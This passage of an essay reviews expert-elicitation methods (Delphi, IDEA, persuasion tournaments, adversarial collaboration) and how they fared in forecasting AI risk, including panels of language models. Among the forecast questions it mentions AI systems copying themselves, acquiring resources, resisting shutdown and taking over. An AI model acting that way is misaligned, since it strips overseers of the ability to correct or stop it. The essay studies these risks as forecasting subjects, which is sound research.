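| First answers | 100 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 220 | 160 | 120 |
| A holds firm, the others move halfway to the mean | 100 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 190 | 154 | 90 |
| A gives in to the majority, the others move halfway to the mean | 160 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 190 | 166 | 35 |
| A explains the count, the others move halfway to A | 100 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 160 | 130 | 60 |

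In the second and third rows, B to E behave identically. If A holds firm, the error of the mean falls from 60 pairs to 54. If A moves towards the other four, believing they can't all be wrong, the error rises to 66 and the range falls to less than a third of what it was. A facilitator who judged the exercise by agreement would therefore prefer the panel with the worse estimate. The median wouldn't show the problem either, since it is 160 in both cases.

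In the last row, the others learn that A counted, which they could not have learned from a number alone. This is the main argument for circulating reasons along with the numbers.

### The record outside AI

Averaging independent answers already improves accuracy, so the fair test of Delphi is whether its final answers are more accurate than a plain average. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments that made this comparison in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi was more accurate than simple averaging in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group methods.

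The first tally is fairly strong evidence that feedback helps. If feedback made no difference, Delphi would win at least twelve of fourteen decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is weaker, since five or more wins out of six would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Neither tally measures the size of the gain, and experimenters may have been slower to publish failures.

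The kind of feedback seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright compared people who saw others' reasons with people who saw only a median and people who answered again without feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be improvements. This fits the seabird example, in which seeing the median moves everyone towards the middle, including the person who was right.

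Hemming and colleagues, who wrote the guide to IDEA for conservation scientists, tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked for estimates of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Judged against the outcomes, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and second estimates were better than first estimates for both individuals and groups. Hemming and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the discussion, which cleared up ambiguous wording. The extra time may also have helped.

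These experiments depend on questions that researchers can score. Many of the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed asked students for almanac facts or short-term forecasts, and the reef events were also near-term. Someone in the group may well know or half remember the answer to such a question, and feedback can spread that knowledge.

No panellist has data that settles when HLMI will arrive. Some may still have better information than others, such as those who work with unreleased models, but their colleagues have little way of identifying them. Sarma and colleagues point out that few forecasts have resolved, so panellists also lack track records to show them whom to follow. The benefits most likely to carry over to AGI dates are those that don't require anyone to know the answer. A panel can still discover that half its members have confused feasibility with adoption, or that most have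 forgotten about hardware shortages. Beyond such corrections, the experiments give much less reason to expect the panel's final date to be closer to the truth.

### Three rounds on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes MIT FutureTech's Delphi of 272 experts, which ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were and judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

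In the second and third rounds, experts saw histograms of the previous round's ratings and anonymous comments from other experts. A language model had summarised the comments, and experts could open the full list below the summary. Written reasons were optional in the first round, so the feedback drew on some experts more than others. Saeri and colleagues reproduce an example on AI that pursues its own goals. The list under "Reasoning" has 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in the subject.

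The experts read each other's reasons. One complained that colleagues were overlooking the part users play in producing toxic content, and another dismissed an argument about biased training data as hand-waving. Neither sounded about to change their mind. A one-shot survey can't collect such replies to specific people's reasons.

Saeri and colleagues don't report, in their paper or its supplement, how the averages or the spread of the estimates changed between the first round and the third. They have put their data online, so someone else could make the comparison if the files keep each round's answers separate. Without it, readers can't tell whether the study's estimates differ from what the same 272 people would have said in a one-shot survey.

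Saeri and colleagues did report where the panel ended up agreeing. For vulnerability and responsibility, they counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it, though the supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. The test was met by 81% of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference may come from the scale, because it stops at five and strong views pile up there.

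Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity, since each answer was a probability distribution. Experts' average severity scores were close, but the probabilities they gave to catastrophe differed sharply, especially for risks with no precedent, such as misaligned AI. They write that these are disagreements "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves", and suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, as a next step. They also distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence might settle how exposed banks are to AI-enabled fraud, but not whether the owner of a data centre is to blame when a customer's software causes harm. It isn't obvious that a panel should agree on the question of blame.

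The comments also exposed faults in the questions. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no entry for harm to an AI. Some experts rated harm to machines and others harm to people, and Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main figures. On another risk, that AI works worse for some groups than for others, an expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Three rounds of feedback helped reveal these ambiguities, but the panel couldn't remove them by revising its numbers because the questions themselves needed rewriting.

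### From a hacking benchmark to malware

A much smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published every expert's first and second answers. It used IDEA to estimate how much language models help criminals write malware. The study took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a record of how long the fastest human team needed for each. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in creating malware. The organisers told them that the chance without a language model was 25%.

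In the two-hour online workshop, the experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Nine of the twenty people invited came. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after the first hour. That left seven experts for the first two tasks, four in Group A and three in Group B, and five for the rest.

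The table below shows the changes between the first and second estimates, calculated from the individual answers. The last column is the distance between the two groups' means, in percentage points.

| Fastest human time on the task | Experts | Range | Median | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 25–75%, then 25.5–30% | 28%, then 28% | 12, then 1 |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 25–55%, then 27–45% | 35%, then 35% | 16, then 14 |
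| 2 hours 3 minutes | 5 | 30–50%, then 30–45% | 30%, then 32% | 10, then 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 5 | 32–60%, then 33–60% | 40%, then 55% | 18, then 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 5 | 37–75%, then 38–75% | 65%, then 70% | 33, then 34 |

Most of the large narrowing on the first task came from one expert, who moved from 75% to 30%. The baseline chance of success was 25%, so this expert had probably given the chance of failure instead. If so, the discussion corrected a misunderstanding, which is what Hemming and colleagues say it is for. But it did not correct the two excluded experts, whose misunderstanding was discovered only after the workshop.

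On the fourth task, feedback brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups by seven points. One member of Group A started at 40%, saw colleagues at 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. The two remaining members of Group B, at 35% and 32%, both settled on 33%.

According to Murray and colleagues, the groups had converged on opposite arguments. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are too tidy to be good evidence about real attacks, and that few people know how to use a language model well. Both arguments are reasonable. If only Group A had met, the study's estimate of the chance of success on the hardest task would have been 72%. With only Group B, it would have been 38%, the number both members gave. In either case, a reader could not have told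 from the agreement within the group that another group would answer so differently.

With three people in one group and two in the other, this may reflect who was in each group more than what happened in the discussion. Murray and colleagues assigned people by employer to balance the groups, not at random, and Group A's first estimates were already higher on the second task. First estimates on later tasks also weren't independent of the group. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had suggested asking "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" instead of whether the task was hard. By then the effects of five rounds of discussion had accumulated, and the change within each task understates the total.

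No one knows the true chance that such a group succeeds, so the study can't show which estimates were better. Murray and colleagues base their claim that IDEA improves accuracy on earlier research, not their own results. They conclude that more hacking puzzles won't help, because the experts disagree about what the puzzles measure. The experts would have to guess less if they had experiments that compare attackers with and without a model.

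### Conformity and dropout

A panel can agree without anyone learning anything. People may move towards the majority because standing apart is uncomfortable or because they assume the majority knows something. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They paid 144 students for accurate answers to factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let them answer each question repeatedly. Some students saw other people's estimates between attempts. These students grew more confident and their answers moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate.

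Defenders of Delphi can reply that the students saw numbers without reasons, which is the weakest form of feedback. Anonymity also removes the pressure to defer to rank, but it doesn't keep people from moving toward the majority, because a histogram shows them where the majority is. Collecting second estimates privately, as IDEA does, has the same limitation.

Moving towards the majority is also often sensible, because someone who knows little about a topic will usually reduce their own error by adopting the panel's average. But it causes a problem if the analyst then counts that person as another independent judge. Saeri and colleagues give a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which recalculates the mean many times from random redraws of the answers and,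 in its usual form, treats the experts as independent. If reading each other's comments had made the experts' answers more alike, the interval would be too narrow, and it might be narrowest where conformity was strongest.

Dropout can produce agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose seven members of a panel estimate a risk at 10% and three at 40%. If the three conclude that nobody is listening and leave, the range falls from 30 percentage points to zero and the mean from 19% to 10%. Analysts can guard against this by comparing only the people who answered in every round or by keeping the last answer of anyone who leaves.

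In the MIT FutureTech Delphi, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. The Delphi on research priorities in *Forecasting AI Progress* kept 12 of its 15 participants for the second round. Dropout on this scale can't account for the high estimates of risk. For example, the MIT FutureTech panel gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. Assuming that only those who finished contributed to this figure, and that people left at the same rate for every risk, the mean would still have been about 10% if everyone who left had answered 0%. Dropout could have had a larger effect on the spread, as in the panel of ten, and only a comparison between rounds would reveal it.

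Saeri and colleagues made it easier for experts to stay on the panel by filling in their earlier answers, which presumably reduced dropout. This also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option, so an unchanged rating may mean that the expert considered the feedback and decided to keep the rating, or that they clicked past it.

Who took part probably matters more. Of the 826 people invited by email or through a colleague's nomination, 163 (20%) took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Feedback can't correct for this because the summary includes only participants' arguments. If sceptics didn't take part, further rounds won't introduce their views.

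### Language models as panellists

Experiments on feedback need many panels, and experts are expensive. Several researchers have therefore replaced the experts with language models, which can answer the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them job titles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies saw a summary of the previous answers and revised their own for up to five rounds, or until the standard deviation of their probabilities fell below ten percentage points. The final forecast gave more weight to copies that had changed their answers less.

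The test used 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended. Barrett and colleagues report that the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus crowd's and better calibrated, meaning that they matched more closely how often the events happened. Good calibration doesn't show that a panel can tell which events are more likely. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated without having distinguished one event from another. Because the forecast combined all the rounds, its score also doesn't show whether the later rounds helped.

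Barrett and colleagues found that the panel's answers varied more on questions it got wrong, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Disagreement may therefore help identify wrong answers, and a procedure that continues until the panel agrees would remove that information.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Scalable Delphi*. They used five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and built panels of five from each model by assigning it different expert roles. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's result and had the panel estimate it from a description and the other systems' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five or six percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average score would have given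 errors of 12 to 20 points.

This is evidence of accuracy, but not of the value of feedback, because the benchmark test used a single round. The task was also easier than those that require expert panels. The panel knew how similar systems had scored on the same benchmark, and when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation disappeared or turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. Forecasters of HLMI's arrival have no list of similar events with known outcomes. The panellists also judged their own uncertainty poorly, since their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

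Lorenz and Fritz tested the full two-round procedure by rerunning three studies of human experts with simulated panels. They could measure agreement with the human experts but not accuracy. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. That is a close match, but Group A had only four members, and three by the end. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the simulated panels' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

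The third study, which broke a ransomware attack into steps, found that feedback removed most of the disagreement between roles played by the same model but little of the disagreement between different models. Different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better guides to uncertainty than the final spread.

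The same study includes an actual case of a mistaken majority, on a question about the size of ransom payments. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the second figure, but in each of two simulated panels, four of the five members started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. The second round did not correct the mistake because most of the panel shared it. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the panellists' reasoning, stated the question more clearly and ran the panels again. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

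## Written reasons and organised argument

Lorenz and Fritz could correct their ransomware question because they had the panellists' reasoning as well as their numbers. Besides exposing misreadings, writing a reason may make an expert think again, and the other experts may learn something from reading it. Adding a text box to a one-shot survey could help the writer and the analyst, but to inform the other respondents, the organisers would have to circulate the reasons and let people revise their answers.

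### What written reasons do

Whether writing down a reason improves the writer's own answer seems to depend on whether the reason supports or opposes that answer. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were. Their calibration improved when they wrote down a reason against the chosen answer, but not when they wrote one for it. People probably have the supporting reasons in mind already, since those are why they chose the answer. A text box labelled only "why?" may therefore collect the reasons that help the writer least.

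Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a similar benefit for numerical estimates in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told them to assume their first answer was wrong, think about why, and estimate again. Averaging each person's two answers improved accuracy more than averaging two guesses made without these instructions, but less than averaging one person's answer with another's.

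It's harder to say how this exercise would affect a forecast of HLMI. A researcher who expects it in 2040 and has to think of an objection might think of a chip shortage, which would delay it, or of AI systems speeding up AI research, which would bring it forward. Either should make the researcher less certain. The exercise therefore seems more likely to widen people's ranges, which is useful if they are overconfident, than to improve their central estimates.

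The most relevant evidence is Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, in which people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but the changes they made were usually improvements. In 1974, Roger Best showed some panels only the median and range of their colleagues' estimates, and showed others the reasons too. The panels that saw reasons were more accurate on one of two questions. These results favour circulating reasons, though the experiments were small.

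Analysts can use written reasons to see how people interpreted a question. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe would be if certain events happened first, such as the passage of new AI regulation. A forecaster could consider how the regulation would change the risk, or what its passage would reveal about the risk, since governments may act only once AI has become alarming. A forecaster who gave a higher risk if regulation passed therefore did not necessarily think regulation was harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues could not tell from the numbers alone which interpretation people had used, but they concluded from the written reasons that most had considered what the event would reveal. They therefore did not treat the answers as estimates of what a policy would achieve.

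Written reasons may also help analysts decide whose forecasts to trust. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), used software to analyse the reasons people wrote in several forecasting tournaments. The top forecasters more often made comparisons with similar past events and weighed conflicting considerations. But this may just be how skilled forecasters write, and a poor forecaster who copied the style would not necessarily improve. It is also much easier to find comparable past events for an election than for advanced AI, where people disagree about which events are similar.

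### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to find out what happens when people with opposing views have a reason to persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked on the questions for four months in 2022. The tournament had four stages:

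1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each mixed team saw a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons, and members could revise once more.

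The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they paid bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Unlike ESPAI respondents, participants therefore had a financial incentive to explain their reasoning well.

Organised argument didn't bring the AI experts and superforecasters to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The ratio was slightly smaller for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, with medians of 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

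The participants disagreed much less about the near future. On 45 shorter-run questions, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late. This five-year difference does not obviously explain why the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight.

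Several participants' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest that the discussions were not ideal for changing minds. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning had faded from memory. That participant had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes often looked hasty. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Dropout was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain the case for worrying about AI had left. Some who stayed were unprepared to explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant, Peter McCluskey, who had forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI advances were mostly hype.

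### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents, often with a neutral moderator, try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Saeri and colleagues suggest this format for disagreements that a Delphi leaves open. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had written good reasons. The 11 in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to give an AI catastrophe more than a 10% chance, and began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

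The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions that might change their minds. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. They paid participants by the hour.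 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Starting median | Final median | Starting mean | Final mean | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Almost all of the movement came from the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the concerned group depends on which average is used.

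Even this modest change was partly a response to the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments and the public had started to take notice. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of policymakers and the public. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one did not explain. Argument with the sceptics can therefore account for at most three of the six changes. Without the written reasons, anyone comparing the first and final medians would have attributed the whole change to the discussion.

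### Looking for a question that would change minds

The organisers had hoped that the two groups disagreed about something observable. If so, they could name a question that would soon be answered, and the answer would reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a crux. With the participants, they collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. They then asked for forecasts with fuller reasons on four questions, which took about an hour each. All but one of the questions concerned events by 2030.

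Two questions appeared in both forms with almost the same wording, so their answers give a rough idea of what an hour's thought changes. One was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median was 40% after ten minutes and 25% after an hour. The other was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, and the group's median fell from 9% to 5%. The sceptics' medians hardly moved on either question. There had been more discussion in the meantime, so the extra time and fuller reasons may not explain the changes. But the drop from 40% to 25% is large enough to cast some doubt on any ten-minute answer from people who find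 the danger plausible, and respondents took about a quarter of an hour to complete the whole of ESPAI.

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each would remove. Call the crux $C$ and the catastrophe $U$. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The share of uncertainty that the crux is expected to remove is

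$$1 - \frac{P(C)\,H\bigl(P(U\mid C)\bigr) + P(\text{not } C)\,H\bigl(P(U\mid \text{not } C)\bigr)}{H\bigl(P(U)\bigr)}.$$

For example, suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance. They would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the crux happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The formula counts this as removing only about 5% of their uncertainty, though it sounds like a major change of mind. The median share for each person's own best question was 5.3% among the concerned participants and 9.5% among the sceptics, although the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

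A crux that informs one side doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the one about METR was the best at this for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two people whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Risk now | Risk if it does | Risk if it does not |
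|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart now. They would be about 30.3 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19.2 if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's probabilities for the crux into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

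$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7,$$

about one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, a reduction of 5.35%. They seem to have calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap.)

Even that one point depends on whose probability one uses. Yael's current forecast is already an average of the two possible later ones, so Yael, using 31.5%, expects no change in the gap. Blake, using 15%, expects it to shrink by almost two points because Yael's forecast will probably fall. People with coherent beliefs can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, or they would have moved already, but they can expect it to move somebody else. A good crux therefore needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean.

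Most of the proposed cruxes failed one of these conditions. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, but the sceptics' median would not change. For most pairs, learning the answer was expected to widen the disagreement. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would be most swayed by people like themselves changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would signal surprising new information, but deference to friends and colleagues would produce the same numbers.

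Some popular subjects of debate made no difference to the median person on either side, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Both groups considered it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being turned off, yet a question about published demonstrations of this had no effect. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who was judging.

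Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so it isn't known how much of the disagreement all the cruxes together would remove. Adding up the percentages would be wrong, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

### Why they did not converge

XPT participants may have continued to disagree because they lacked the time or motivation to understand each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 33%, considered whether the incentives were bad. He also doubted that participants could absorb an unfamiliar argument in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. If this explanation is right, people who spend longer on one question with better support should agree more.

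The 2023 project provided most of what the critics had asked for, but the groups still barely changed their views. They could also describe each other's positions well. When asked for the other side's best arguments, the concerned participants mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of empirical evidence for AI risk, which the sceptics had also cited. The sceptics mentioned the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI systems safe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many unlikely things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because this argument mirrors the sceptics' own, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

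More time might still have helped. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about both projects, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried, so there is no evidence against it either. But anyone who blames the disagreement on a lack of effort has to explain why the first several dozen hours did so little to reduce it.

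The participants may instead have started from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a relevant theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two people reason perfectly by the rules of probability and start from the same prior (the same probabilities before seeing any evidence), they cannot disagree once their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. So when people keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions fails. The paper singles out the assumption of identical priors as doubtful, and the assumption of perfect rationality is not much more plausible.

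Two people with different priors can read the same evidence alike and still end up further apart in percentage points. Odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a number that measures the strength of the evidence, so people who read the evidence alike multiply by the same number. For example, one person might start at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and another at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Bad news that multiplies both people's odds by ten takes them to 77% and 1%, which widens the gap between them. Good news that divides their odds by ten takes them to 3.2% and 0.01%, which narrows it. The gap between Blake and Yael follows the same pattern, widening if METR finds dangerous abilities and narrowing if it doesn't.

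The participants also disagreed about what should count as evidence. If METR found the abilities, the sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments some weight and compared the arrival of advanced AI with the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out.

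If these are general differences in outlook, they should show up on other subjects too. They did in the XPT, where people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This is suggestive, but some people may simply give larger numbers than others when asked about unlikely events. A commenter on the 2023 project argued that if the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only when they are about AI, this trust isn't a general outlook and may be special pleading. Asking the same people to judge long arguments about unrelated subjects would help test whether it is.

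Selection explains part of the 2023 result. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already been through months of argument in the XPT and still ended at or below 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by the case for AI risk had probably left the pool by then. On this account, people drawn at random from the same professions would converge more than these 22 did. One commenter thought that an argument that fails to persuade careful forecasters after many hours is probably weak. A member of the concerned group replied that failing to persuade people chosen for disagreeing is very different from failing to persuade people chosen at random.

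The reply is right about the 2023 project, but the XPT's superforecasters were not chosen for their views on AI, and few of them changed their minds either. The XPT had a milder selection effect. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. This helps explain why the groups began far apart, but it does less to explain why discussion didn't bring them closer, unless people with social ties to a view are also harder to argue out of it.

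Finally, there may be too little evidence to settle the question. In that case, reasonable people would agree about the next few years, for which data exist, and disagree about 2100. However long they talked, they would reach agreement only as events unfolded. The XPT's near-agreement on shorter-run questions fits this explanation, as does the weakness of the cruxes for 2030.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show why scarce evidence can produce very different estimates. Suppose you know that one side of the die has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and you have no basis for choosing a figure within that range. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and recommends reporting how far the evidence supports an outcome separately from how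 far it leaves the outcome open. If that is right, the estimates of sceptics and concerned people should overlap much more when each person gives a lower and an upper figure instead of a single number. Organisers of the next panel could easily test this.

Scarce evidence can't be the whole explanation, because someone who felt ignorant about AI risk would not naturally answer 0.1%, which is a confident forecast. The sceptics reached that figure by assuming that the future will resemble the past unless someone shows otherwise. The most plausible explanation is that evidence about 2100 is so thin that people's starting assumptions largely determine their answers, and discussion adds arguments but very little new evidence. Selection then made the 2023 groups more stubborn than most. If so, the next panel will also fail to converge, but both groups' forecasts will move when AI systems do something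 that one group had not expected.

### Is it worth understanding a disagreement?

Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to convert the other side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants often understood better when each theory holds, even if nobody had abandoned one.

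The AI project had a similar benefit, because it showed that the dispute was largely about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045.

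The thousand-year question had a longer time limit than the original and also counted the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But this broader definition of disaster doesn't seem to explain most of the agreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the two groups' medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%. Several sceptics said explicitly that they didn't think AI was safe, and one called a 1% risk high, which a reader might not have guessed from the headline figures of 0.12% and 20% alone.

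Argument also exposes bad questions before they go to thousands of people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the disasters he expected from AI taking power. He thought that in most of them the economy would grow rapidly and some people would survive, but with no control over their future. The Institute replied that it had struggled to define such outcomes precisely and would use his examples in later questions.

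In the interview, Karger adds that published forecasts give policy debates a starting point. People can say whether they are more or less worried than the panel, and why, instead of leaving their assumptions unstated. That is a fair case for publishing numbers. A one-shot survey can also provide numbers, but it can't provide the list of events that would change people's minds.

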